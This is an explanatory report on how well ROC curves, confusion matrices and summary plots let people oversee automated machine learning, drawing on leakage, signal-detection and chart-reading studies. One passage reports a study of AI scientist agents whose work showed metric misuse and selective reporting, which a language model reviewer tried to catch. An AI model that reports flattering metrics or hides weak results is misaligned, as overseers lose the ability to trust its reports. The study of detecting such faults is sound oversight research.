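# Whether charts and dashboards help people oversee automated machine learning

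## What automated machine learning produces and how oversight of it can be measured

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that prepares data, picks a type of predictive model, tunes it and tests it with little human input. It starts from a table of past cases with known outcomes, such as hospital patients who did or did not go into septic shock. It produces a pipeline, the full chain of steps from the raw table to a trained model that can predict outcomes for new cases. A data scientist who builds a pipeline by hand makes dozens of choices and sees what most of them do, but an AutoML user mostly sees a page of charts and summary figures at the end and has to decide from that whether to use the model.

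A model can score well in testing and still fail in real use. One common worry is data leakage, which is information in training or testing that would not be available in real use. Suppose a table for predicting infection has a column for a drug that doctors prescribe only after diagnosing the infection. The model will base its predictions on the prescription, score almost perfectly in testing, and be useless for patients who have not been diagnosed yet. The software is working as designed and raises no error, so the person looking at the charts has to notice the problem.

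### PennAI and Aliro

PennAI is a free automated machine learning system that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built for biomedical scientists. *A System for Accessible Artificial Intelligence* (Olson, Sipper and colleagues, 2017) describes its first version, which had a menu of six classification algorithms with a few settings each, an engine to run them, a database to store every result, a component that recommended or launched further analyses, and visual displays. Its successor, Aliro, has the same overall structure. The project is now housed at the Cedars-Sinai medical centre, whose *Cores and Services* page describes the intended users as people "without any training or experience" who load a dataset and push a button.

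According to Aliro's *Analysis Quickstart*, the researcher uploads a table, names the outcome column, and marks any columns that hold categories. Aliro's user guide also requires every value to be a number, every cell to be filled, and the file to be smaller than 8 megabytes. Much of the data preparation therefore happens by hand before the automation starts, and many of the mistakes that could spoil the analysis happen at that stage too. The researcher then either chooses an algorithm or switches on the AI, which by default makes ten recommendations and runs them. Each finished run has a results page with the model's accuracy on training and test data, a bar chart of the ten most important input columns and, for classification problems, a confusion matrix. If there are only two classes, the page also has an ROC curve.

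The recommender borrows its method from film recommendation. La Cava, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating recommender systems for AI-driven biomedical informatics*, treated each dataset as a viewer and each algorithm configuration (an algorithm plus its settings) as a film. The "rating" is a test score. To get it, the software splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and averages the results once every part has had its turn, a procedure called cross-validation. The method that did best in their tests predicts the score of configuration *a* on dataset *d* as

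predicted score = μ + b(a) + b(d) + q(a) · p(d)

Here μ is the average score over all runs so far, b(a) is how far the configuration's scores tend to be above or below that average, and b(d) is the same measure for the dataset, since some prediction problems are easier than others. The last term represents how well the configuration and dataset suit each other. It multiplies two lists of numbers, one for each. The software starts with random numbers and adjusts them as results come in.

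To illustrate the learning step with invented numbers, suppose μ = 0.75, b(a) = 0.03, b(d) = −0.08 and the match term is 0.04, which gives a predicted score of 0.74. The software runs the configuration and it scores 0.80, an error of 0.06. The software then adjusts every term slightly to reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, b(a) rises from 0.03 to 0.036 (ignoring a small correction that keeps the numbers from growing too large). PennAI begins with about a million earlier results from 165 public datasets, so a new user does not have to wait for it to learn from scratch.

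The test score is the only measure of success in this loop. If a leaked column raises the scores on a dataset, the recommender records those runs as good and suggests similar ones.

The published evaluations tested the recommendations. La Cava and colleagues ran 300 trials of each recommendation method on the 165 datasets, for which an exhaustive earlier benchmark had established the best configuration. They measured how far each recommendation fell short of the best in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies within each class. If the best configuration reaches 0.90 and the recommended one reaches 0.81, the shortfall is 0.09/0.90, or 10%. PennAI came within 1% of the best about as often as AutoSklearn, a widely used AutoML tool, and within 5% slightly less often. It did better than a second tool, HyperoptSklearn.

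No users judged any results in these tests. Olson and colleagues had predicted that heatmaps and other summary displays would help people "assess how well the PennAI assistant is doing", but they did not test this. *Aliro* (Choi, Moran and colleagues, 2023) presents PennAI's successor through a worked example about Alzheimer's disease, in which imagined researchers spot outliers in a scatterplot and have the software remove them. The example is a plausible illustration of what charts are for, but it does not show that real researchers would see the outliers or that removing them would be right. *Position* (2024), which calls for a more human-centred AutoML, likewise argues that interpretable results and a good explanation interface could let users learn about the modelling task.

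In the Alzheimer's case, the researchers remove the outliers by typing a request into a chat window. A language model writes Python code, and Aliro runs it unchanged. Language-model agents now carry out the whole analysis from a written request, planning the steps and writing and running the code. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 of these agents and found that over 90% had no explicit trust and safety mechanisms. *Biomni* describes a biomedical agent that needs no code from the scientist and shows its intermediate steps for inspection. Users of all these systems still receive results they did not produce themselves.

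### From ten scores to an ROC curve

Most classifiers give each case a score, and a person or a program then picks a threshold above which to flag the case. Take ten patients, five of whom have a disease, whom a model has scored between 0 and 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the model flags six of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Has the disease (5) | 4 true positives | 1 false negative |
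| Healthy (5) | 2 false positives | 3 true negatives |

This is a confusion matrix, a table that counts a classifier's right and wrong answers by true class and predicted class. The true positive rate is the share of diseased patients the model flags, here 4/5 or 0.8. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags, here 2/5 or 0.4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate (4/5) and the share of healthy patients the model does not flag (3/5), or 0.7.

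The matrix describes only one threshold. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. You can draw one by hand by listing the patients from the highest score to the lowest and lowering the threshold past them one at a time. Each diseased patient moves the curve up by a fifth, and each healthy patient moves it right by a fifth.

| Threshold lowered to | This patient is | True positive rate | False positive rate |
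|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | diseased | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | diseased | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.80 | healthy | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.70 | diseased | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.65 | diseased | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | healthy | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | healthy | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | diseased | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | healthy | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | healthy | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If a model ranked every diseased patient above every healthy one, its curve would go straight up the left side and then across the top, while random guessing would produce a curve close to the diagonal. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the model ranks diseased patients above healthy ones. Here the area consists of five columns, each 0.2 wide, with heights of 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, so the AUC is 0.2 × 4.0 = 0.80.

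The AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so it can also be found by counting pairs. Five diseased and five healthy patients make 25 pairs. The healthy patient with a score of 0.80 ranks below two of the diseased patients, the healthy patients at 0.55 and 0.45 rank below four each, and the healthy patients at 0.30 and 0.10 rank below all five. So 20 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, which again gives an AUC of 0.80. The AUC leaves out information a user may badly need, such as how rare the disease is.

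La Cava and colleagues used PennAI to predict septic shock from intensive-care records, with 29,250 patients for training and 6,284 for testing. They picked the model with the best cross-validation AUC, 0.90, and it scored 0.85 on the test patients. A neural network scored 0.86 but took over 30 hours to train, compared with two minutes for the chosen model. Two of the models they rejected had similar cross-validation scores, 0.84 for a logistic regression and 0.85 for a support vector machine (another standard type of classifier), so anyone overseeing the process with only those scores would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. On the test patients, the logistic regression fell to 0.74, while the support vector machine scored 0.84.

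They also looked at which inputs mattered most to the chosen model. The top two were a measure of consciousness and the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure. They counted this in the model's favour because doctors use both to assess septic shock. Charts are supposed to make this kind of check possible, but here experts were checking their own system, in a case where nothing seems to have been wrong.

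### Twenty analyses and three users

A person who reviews automated analyses has to classify each one as faulty or sound, so the same arithmetic applies to people as to classifiers. Psychologists were among the first to use it. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces ROC analysis to statistics and the study of perception in the early 1950s. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI and argue that detecting errors reliably is crucial to the job.

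When a person oversees AutoML, the detection rate is the share of faulty analyses they identify, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound analyses they reject. Researchers can compute these rates only if they know which analyses are faulty, so they often plant the faults themselves. Suppose a study has 20 analyses, 10 of them faulty. Ana accepts everything, so both her rates are 0%. Ben rejects 8 faulty analyses and 2 sound ones, so his detection rate is 80% and his false alarm rate is 20%. Carla rejects 8 faulty analyses and 8 sound ones, so both her rates are 80%.

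| User | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct decisions | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0/10 = 0% | 0/10 = 0% | 10/20 = 50% | 100% |
| Ben | 8/10 = 80% | 2/10 = 20% | 16/20 = 80% | 50% |
| Carla | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% | 10/20 = 50% | 20% |

Only Ben can tell sound analyses from faulty ones. Ben and Carla would appear equally skilled in a study that reported only detection, although Carla rejects sound analyses as readily as faulty ones. They also have the same rate of overreliance, which is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, because each accepts two in ten faulty analyses. Counting correct decisions distinguishes Ben from the others but gives Ana and Carla the same score, although Ana accepts everything and Carla almost nothing. The share of analyses accepted, which measures how often the user agrees with the system, is 50% for Ben and would be about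 the same for someone who decided by tossing a coin.

Wixted gives a standard way to measure the two separately. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For Ben that is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. For Carla it is zero. Ana's rates of zero have no z-value, but the usual fix of replacing 0 out of 10 with half a case out of 10 gives Ana a sensitivity of zero as well. The criterion, c, is minus the average of the two z-values and measures how much evidence a person wants before rejecting something. Ben's is 0, Carla's is −0.84 (quick to reject) and Ana's is about 1.6 (very slow to reject). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the point that accuracy and agreement figures can hide a shift in this threshold. A new chart that only made everyone more suspicious would lead some people who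 judge like Ana to judge like Carla, which would raise the detection rate without making anyone better at the task.

A study of oversight has to include sound analyses as well as faulty ones. Wixted gives the example of a memory test that shows people only faces they have seen before. Someone who says "yes" every time gets full marks and may remember nothing. Similarly, if every analysis in a study is faulty, someone who rejects them all gets full marks, even if they can't tell a faulty analysis from a sound one.

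Two cautions apply even to a study that reports both rates. Faults may be much rarer in real work than in an experiment. If 5 analyses in 100 are faulty and Ben performs as before, Ben will catch 4 of them and wrongly reject 19 of the 95 sound ones, so only about one rejection in six will be justified. A reviewer in that position may well start to ignore their own doubts. One person's result on ten faulty analyses is also imprecise. Catching eight of the ten is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

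The rates measure whether a person catches faults but not why a person misses them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for successful monitoring. The right information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The leaked drug column would probably show up near the top of Aliro's bar chart of important inputs, but the researcher would still have to look at that bar and know that the drug comes after the diagnosis. If the leak came instead from copies of the same patients in both the training and the test data, none of the charts on the results page would show it directly, so reading them more carefully would not help.

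### Why average trust is the wrong measure

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, because it is easy to ask. The research tradition behind this question grew out of work on industrial automation, where designers wanted to help operators decide when to rely on their tools, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). Its goal was always calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability, rather than high trust. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) quotes the standard definition of calibration, from the engineers John Lee and Katrina See: "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that people therefore need to recognise when a system is reliable and when it is not, and that raising or lowering their average trust does not achieve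 this.

Average trust doesn't measure calibration. Suppose three people rate their trust in each of the 20 analyses from 1 to 7. The first gives every analysis a 4, the second gives the sound ones a 6 and the faulty ones a 2, and the third gives the sound ones a 2 and the faulty ones a 6. All three average 4. If a chart then raises every rating by one point, each person's average rises to 5, but the gap between their ratings of sound and faulty analyses, which measures calibration, doesn't change.

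Average trust ratings can be useful when researchers show one group a reliable system and another group an unreliable one, because the first group should report more trust if trust is calibrated. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, the typical test varies the system's trustworthiness but measures how much people rely on it. An average from a single system and a single set of charts cannot show whether people trusted the right results.

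*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also cites earlier findings that self-reported trust does not reliably predict behaviour, and so measures the two separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews studies of appropriate reliance, which it defines as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Only 22 of 729 search results met the review's criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Seven of those studies reported that their attempts to improve it had a positive effect, five reported a negative effect and six reported no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so they provide little evidence of how trained data scientists would do.

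Studies of charts and dashboards measure three different outcomes: which display people like or find easy to use, how much trust they report, usually on a rating scale, and how well they detect errors. Measuring error detection requires both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Researchers tend to measure preference and trust because these need only a questionnaire, whereas error detection needs analyses with known faults. *Engineering Trustworthy Automation* (Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz, 2025) assesses an AutoML prototype for novices on trust, understandability and user experience. Those are reasonable goals for a beginners' tool, but Ana could give it the highest rating on all three and still accept every faulty analysis.

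## What people read from ROC curves and confusion matrices

Clearer labels and better training can help people use a chart to spot a fault, but only if the chart contains some sign of it. One can work out which faults leave a sign in ROC curves and confusion matrices.

### A good curve for a rare disease

Suppose a model screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. At the chosen threshold its true positive rate is 0.9 and its false positive rate is 0.1.

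| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ill (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Healthy (9,900) | 990 | 8,910 |

In a group of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, a model that flags 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy will flag 1,080 people. Only 90 of them are ill, so about 8% of its alarms are right. The ROC curve doesn't show this. The point for this threshold is close to the top left corner, and even straight lines from it to the two ends of the curve would give an AUC of 0.90. If half of the 10,000 people were ill, the same two rates would produce 4,500 true alarms and 500 false ones, so 90% of the alarms would be right, but the curve would be the same.

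Statisticians call the share of alarms that are right the precision, and doctors call it the positive predictive value. If r is the share of people who have the disease, then

precision = r × true positive rate / (r × true positive rate + (1 − r) × false positive rate)

If 1% of cases are positive (r = 0.01), a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 has a precision of 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083. The ROC curve plots these two rates but does not show r.

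Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC curves can mislead people when one class is rare. They compare a classifier's results on two sets of 20 cases, one with 10 positives and 10 negatives, the other with 5 positives and 15 negatives. The classifier has a true positive rate of 0.6, a false positive rate of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.6 on both sets, but its precision drops from 0.6 on the first to 0.33 on the second. They recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the true positive rate (recall) as the threshold moves.

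The ten patients from the earlier ROC example show the difference. With the threshold at 0.65, the model flags four diseased patients and one healthy one, so its precision is 4/5. If each healthy patient is replaced by 20 people with the same score, the ROC curve doesn't change, because the model still flags the same share of healthy people at every threshold. At 0.65 that share is a fifth, which is now 20 people instead of one, so precision falls to 4/24, or 17%.

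A precision-recall curve is harder to judge at a glance because its baseline depends on r, the share of people who are positive. Flagging people at random gives a precision of r, which is 0.5 when the classes are equal, 0.09 when there are ten negatives for every positive, and 0.01 in the screening example. A precision of 8% in that example looks poor on the plot, but it is eight times what random flagging would achieve, and it might be acceptable if the next step is a cheap and harmless blood test.

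Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, defend the ROC curve, arguing that it does not depend on how common positive cases are. They simulated three classifiers of different skill on datasets of 10,000 cases, with positives making up a half, a tenth or a hundredth of the total, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUC stayed the same whatever the mix, while the area under its precision-recall curve changed drastically. In one example, the same point on the ROC curve corresponds to a precision of 0.87 when a tenth of cases are positive and 0.39 when a hundredth are. Subtracting the random baseline from the precision-recall area, or dividing by it, did not make the results comparable. Richardson and colleagues suggest that people who care mostly about the top-scoring cases measure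 the area under the ROC curve only up to a low false positive rate, such as 0.1.

The arithmetic is the same in both papers. Someone comparing models that different hospitals tested on different mixes of patients needs a measure that doesn't depend on the mix. An AutoML user deciding whether to switch on a model in one clinic needs to know how many of its alarms will be false there. A ROC curve is enough for this user if the page also gives the number of ill and healthy people, because the user can then calculate precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

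A confusion matrix already contains those numbers, but they describe the test data, which may not resemble the people screened in the clinic. If researchers had tested the screening model on 500 patients and 500 healthy volunteers, the matrix would show 450 true alarms and 50 false ones. A reader who didn't know how the researchers recruited people would not realise that precision would fall from 90% in the test to 8% in the clinic.

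The AUC also leaves out the threshold. A model in use has one fixed threshold, so *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* recommends that developers not rely on area measures alone and always report the true positive rate and precision at that threshold. A clinician interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* similarly said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still not a good one if it strikes the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for the question at hand. Most of the predictive models covered in *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Extracellular Vesicle Platforms for Diagnosis and Treatment*, a review of tests for kidney disease, come with an AUC but no preset threshold and no precision for the people who would take the test.

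### Data leakage leaves no mark on the curve

A reader can correct for a rare disease with one extra number, but no such correction exists for data leakage. The ROC curve depends only on the model's scores and the true classes. Suppose the healthy patient who scored 0.80 in the ten-patient example was also in the training data by mistake. The model has memorised this patient as healthy and now gives a score of 0.05. The number of correctly ordered pairs rises from 20 to 23 out of 25, and the AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.92. At a threshold of 0.5, the confusion matrix now has one false positive instead of two.

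Even someone skilled at reading ROC curves cannot detect the leak from the new curve alone. A better model that had properly learned to recognise such patients as healthy could have given the same ten scores, and its curve would be identical. The same is true of any leak, because a sound model could in principle have put the patients in the same order.

A reader who knows from other sources how predictable the outcome is might become suspicious when a curve looks too good, but this works only when the leak is large. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a case where it probably would not have worked. They searched for studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars and found 12 that tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leaks. These were the only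 four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, and all four had appeared in leading political science journals.

Three of the leaks came from the way researchers filled in missing values. Software usually estimates a missing value from the rest of the table. If the table includes the test rows, information about them can pass into the training data, and the test no longer uses unseen cases. One of the four studies filled in its training and test data together, and two others wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values. In one of these two, the complex model's lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error. In the other three studies, the complex models did no better than logistic regression after correction. A real improvement might also produce a lead as large as 0.14. Kapoor and Narayanan found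 the errors by reading the papers and their code, and then reran the analyses.

Their re-analysis also found a problem unrelated to leakage, which is that most of the studies didn't report uncertainty when they compared models. Nine of the 12 gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty for these comparisons. One study reported an AUC of 0.85 from test data that contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war, and the 95% interval around that figure runs from 0.66 to 0.95. An unsmoothed ROC curve would rise in 11 visible steps, but a smoothed one hides how few outbreaks there were.

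Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. One is giving the model an input it should not have, such as blood pressure drugs in a study that predicted high blood pressure. Like the infection drug described earlier, such an input might show up in a chart of important inputs. The other types come from how someone collected, prepared or split the data. For example, the researchers may have used the test data to choose the inputs, tested on records from before the training period, or put samples from the same patient in both the training and test data. In a study of autism, leaving out borderline cases made the test easier than real diagnosis. To find faults like these, a reviewer needs the code or a record of where the data came from.

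Leakage is common in published work. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that together found it in 294 papers. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These figures do not give the share of machine learning papers that have leaks, because the list includes only reviews that found problems. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their count a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

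They propose a form with 21 questions, rather than a chart, in which researchers have to argue that their data is free of each type of leak. They report that the form would have exposed the leaks in all four civil war studies, although they already knew about those leaks when they tried it. They also concede that wrong answers can give reviewers false assurance, and that nobody can check the answers without the code and data.

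A test with automated reviewers gives some idea of how much code and logs can add. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) used a language model to look for faults in the work of AI scientist systems, which are agents that run experiments and write papers about them. One fault was metric misuse, or reporting a flattering performance measure instead of one that fits the research aim. Another was selective reporting, or trying several models and reporting only those with the best test results.

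| Fault | What the reviewer saw | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric misuse | Paper only | 42% | 44% |
| Metric misuse | Paper, logs and code | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | Paper only | 32% | 25% |
| Selective reporting | Paper, logs and code | 67% | 27% |

Given only the paper under review, the reviewer flagged sound work for metric misuse slightly more often than faulty work, so it could not tell them apart. Access to the logs and code made a large difference in detecting both faults. The reviewer was a language model, so the result shows that the logs and code contain the evidence, but people given the same logs might do better or worse. The study adds that finding leakage often requires checking the full record of when and how the system used each dataset.

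### Reading a confusion matrix

Many people cannot extract the information that a chart contains. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, tested this with a real algorithm that predicts whether defendants in Florida will reoffend. They began with seven interviews and a survey of 102 people. All seven interviewees and 98% of those surveyed had trouble with terms such as "false positive". One interviewee knew what a positive result from a doctor meant but could not tell whether "positive" here meant that the defendant was high-risk or had actually reoffended. Of the survey participants, 54% were also unsure in which direction to read the confusion matrix, and 45% were confused by its layers of headings.

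The researchers then ran an online experiment with 483 people, none of whom had seen or heard of a confusion matrix. Each participant saw results for two groups of defendants in one of five formats and answered 11 questions. For four questions, participants had to find a number in the display, such as how many people in group A did not reoffend although the algorithm had labelled them high-risk. Four required comparisons or percentages, and three were about what would happen to a new defendant.

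| Format | Correct answers out of 11 | Self-rated ease, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 6.65 | 2.91 |
| Matrix with everyday labels | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Tree diagram with everyday labels | 8.20 | 5.05 |
| Bar chart with everyday labels | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Flow chart with everyday labels | 8.91 | 4.76 |

People answered about one and a half more questions correctly when terms like "positive" were replaced with plain descriptions like "labelled high risk". The evidence for this is strong, and the change takes little effort. The flow chart's further gain of 0.73 correct answers is less certain, because the p-value is about 0.03, the researchers compared three new designs with the relabelled matrix, and the flow chart did not do significantly better than the bar chart. People did not find the flow chart easier to use than the relabelled matrix and if anything rated it slightly lower, perhaps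 because it was unfamiliar. A designer who relied only on ratings might therefore have rejected the format that produced the most correct answers.

The questions about new defendants were the hardest. Participants answered an average of 1.27 of the three correctly with the standard matrix, and only about 2.1 even with the flow chart. These questions are the closest to what an overseer needs to know, which is how the model will treat the next person. The experiment was still easier than oversight in one respect, because each question specified which figure to find, whereas a reviewer with a page of results has to decide which figures matter. The algorithm's results also contained no planted fault, so the scores measure comprehension and cannot be used to estimate a detection rate.

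### Reading an ROC curve

Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019), in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, compared ROC curves, confusion matrices and Classee, a bar chart they designed to show the numbers of right and wrong answers. They recruited 18 people: six who worked in machine learning, six who worked in mathematics or a related field, and six who did neither. Each person used one type of display, so only two people covered each combination of background and display. The participants thought aloud while they worked through 15 tasks, such as choosing a threshold for a cancer test that should miss as few cases as possible.

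For two-class problems, the machine learning and mathematics groups made almost no mistakes with any display. Other participants made more, and those who used a confusion matrix were often confident in their wrong answers, while those who used ROC curves or bar charts were less sure. When the problems had several classes and the questions were about the errors to expect in real use, most answers were wrong at first, and only people with bar charts then improved. The sample is far too small to establish which display is best, and the researchers were testing their own invention, so their notes on how people went wrong are more useful than the scores.

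Five of the six people with ROC curves had to reread the definitions of the rates repeatedly. Some mistook the rates for numbers of errors, and others mistook the true positive rate for precision. In the screening example above, confusing the true positive rate with precision would lead a reader to believe that 90% of alarms are right when the true figure is 8%. Five of the six people with confusion matrices mixed up the rows and columns, and so confused false positives with false negatives.

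One task is particularly relevant to oversight because the ROC display lacked the information needed to answer it. The task required knowing which classes the model confused with each other, but for problems with several classes the display showed only one dot per class. Some participants remarked that information was missing, but others did not notice and answered anyway. Participants still gave the display good ratings for simplicity. The researchers suspect that its simple appearance, a few dots on a grid, hid how complex the data was and led people to wrong answers.

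People who work with models do not always know these charts. One of the machine learning participants, whose job included testing classifiers, knew accuracy but not ROC curves or confusion matrices, and explained that "Clients only ask for accuracy". This participant also could not recall the formula for accuracy.

Doctors have used ROC curves to assess diagnostic tests for decades. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies published up to September 2013, but only one covered ROC curves. That study surveyed doctors about their own habits, and fewer than 1% reported knowing and using ROC curves or likelihood ratios (another summary of a test's accuracy).

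Most of the other studies gave health professionals the numbers directly. In a typical question, 1% of a group of women have breast cancer, and mammography detects 80% of the cancers but also gives a positive result for 10% of the healthy women. The participant has to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, which is about 7%. In the 13 studies that reported accuracy on such questions, 0% to 61% of participants answered correctly, and most errors were overestimates. Yet in four studies, 76% to 88% of doctors could pick the correct definition of sensitivity, the medical name for the true positive rate. Knowing what one axis of an ROC curve means is evidently not enough to work out how many alarms will be false.

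People's own judgments of how well they understand these measures are also unreliable. In one study, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) and positive predictive value, but only one could define any of them in an interview.

People understand test accuracy better from counts of people than from percentages. Five studies in the review found that estimates improved when the question described, for example, 10 women with cancer out of 1,000, of whom 8 test positive, and 990 without it, of whom 99 test positive. Zhelev, Garside and Hyde (2013), in *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare decision makers*, saw the same effect when they watched 21 clinicians, researchers and policy makers read published reviews of diagnostic tests. One review reported that a test for a fungal infection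 had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 81%, and several readers struggled with these terms. The review also described 100 patients, eight of whom had the infection. At one threshold, doctors would miss two infected patients and treat 17 people unnecessarily, and at a higher threshold they would miss three and treat five unnecessarily. Readers immediately understood this choice between two points on an ROC curve.

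The reviews also contained summary ROC plots, which combine the results of many studies in one chart. Readers who knew little about diagnostic research skipped them, and even some who had seen ROC curves before gave up when there was no key. People who had never seen such a plot interpreted it reasonably well when it had a detailed legend and a plain explanation in the text. Legends and everyday labels therefore seem to be the easiest improvements for both charts, although Zhelev and colleagues judged understanding from interviews and did not score it.

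None of these studies planted a faulty model and asked people to find it. A brief search found no study that measured how well people detect errors from an ROC curve. The search used one arXiv query and two PubMed queries about how people read ROC curves and AUC, and one of the PubMed queries covered only work from June 2024 onwards. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* similarly reports that most research on health professionals concerns whether they accept AI tools, and that the skills needed to judge a model's performance are seldom required or tested.

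## Finding data faults in summary plots

ROC curves and confusion matrices show how a model performed in testing, but many faults start earlier, in the data. Some are visible in a summary plot, a chart that condenses one or more columns of data. For example, some software, such as Aliro, rejects tables with empty cells, so a researcher might fill every empty cell in an age column with the average age. A chart of the column should then have a sharp spike at that age. Researchers planted a similar spike at age 38 in a study of data scientists described later.

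Three kinds of summary plot are common. A histogram divides the range of values into bars of equal width and counts the values in each. A density plot shows a smooth curve that is high where values are common. A dot plot puts one dot on a line for each value. Analysts often use these charts to check a column quickly before they use it.

### The lineup experiment

In *Looks Good To Me*, Correll, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how often people see data faults in summary plots. They used the lineup method, in which a person sees 20 small charts and has to pick out the one drawn from data with a fault. The other 19 are drawn from clean random data. A person who guesses has a 5% chance of being right.

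Each chart showed 50 values. The clean values came from a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. For a spike, the researchers gave 10, 15 or 20 of the 50 points exactly the same value. For a gap, they removed 10, 15 or 20 neighbouring values from the middle of a larger sample. For outliers, they put that many values in a clump far from the rest. They drew each fault as a histogram, a density plot and a dot plot, with three design settings per chart type. Every participant saw all 81 resulting lineups.

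The researchers recruited 32 people online and excluded two from the analysis because they had failed every practice lineup. The other 30 picked the right chart 48.6% of the time and took about 11 seconds per lineup. Individual scores ranged from 11% to 85%.

| | Density plot | Dot plot | Histogram | All charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 63% | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| Outliers | 64% | 42% | 40% | 49% |
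| Gap | 44% | 47% | 26% | 39% |
| All faults | 57% | 48% | 41% | 49% |

Density plots were clearly best for finding outliers and histograms were clearly worst for finding gaps, but the differences for spikes were not significant. Histograms are the standard chart in many data preparation tools, yet they did not perform significantly better than the other charts for any fault. People found spikes and gaps more easily when they involved 15 or 20 points than when they involved 10, but the number of outliers made no significant difference.

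Picking one chart out of 20 is harder than judging a single chart, so a score of 49% is better than it sounds. Under the standard signal detection model, that score requires a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. This is close to the sensitivity of Ben in the earlier example, who caught 80% of faulty analyses and wrongly rejected 20% of sound ones.

Checking real data is harder in other ways. The researchers told participants which type of fault to look for, and every lineup contained one. The faults were also large, affecting at least a fifth of the data. The other 19 charts helped by showing how much clean samples vary by chance, whereas an analyst usually has just one dataset. But the participants were not experts, and the numbers did not stand for anything real. Someone who knows that a column holds ages might notice a fault that these participants would miss. Participants had to choose a chart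 every time, so the experiment could not measure how often they would have raised a false alarm about clean data.

### How default settings hide a fault

*Looks Good To Me* opens with two plots of the same 50 points, ten of which share one value. Only 35% of participants found the faulty chart among density plots with heavy smoothing, but 85% found it among dot plots with faint, see-through dots.

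To make a density plot, software places a small bell curve on every point and adds the curves together. The width of these curves, called the bandwidth, determines how smooth the result is. A common default, Silverman's rule, sets it to about 1.06 times the standard deviation divided by the fifth root of the number of points, which here gives 0.07. With that bandwidth, a spike in the middle of the data makes the peak about 1.3 times as high as it would be for clean data. Random samples of 50 vary a good deal anyway, so the chart looks like an ordinary bell curve with a rather tall middle. With a bandwidth of 0.0175, the narrowest in the experiment, the peak is about 2.5 times as high and very narrow.

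Bar width has a similar effect in a histogram. Sturges' rule, another common default, takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of points, adds one and rounds up, which gives seven bars for 50 points. If the bars cover the range from 0 to 1, the middle one holds about 18 points in a clean sample and about 25 in a sample with a spike of ten. With 28 bars, the spike raises a bar near the middle from about 5 points to 14. Software also tends to scale a histogram to its tallest bar, so a spike in the middle may only make the other bars look a little shorter.

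Wide bars are even worse for finding gaps. Removing 15 points from the middle leaves a hole about 0.09 wide, but each of the seven bars is 0.14 wide, so no bar is empty. Participants found only 7% of the gaps in seven-bar histograms, barely better than guessing, and 36% in histograms with 14 bars.

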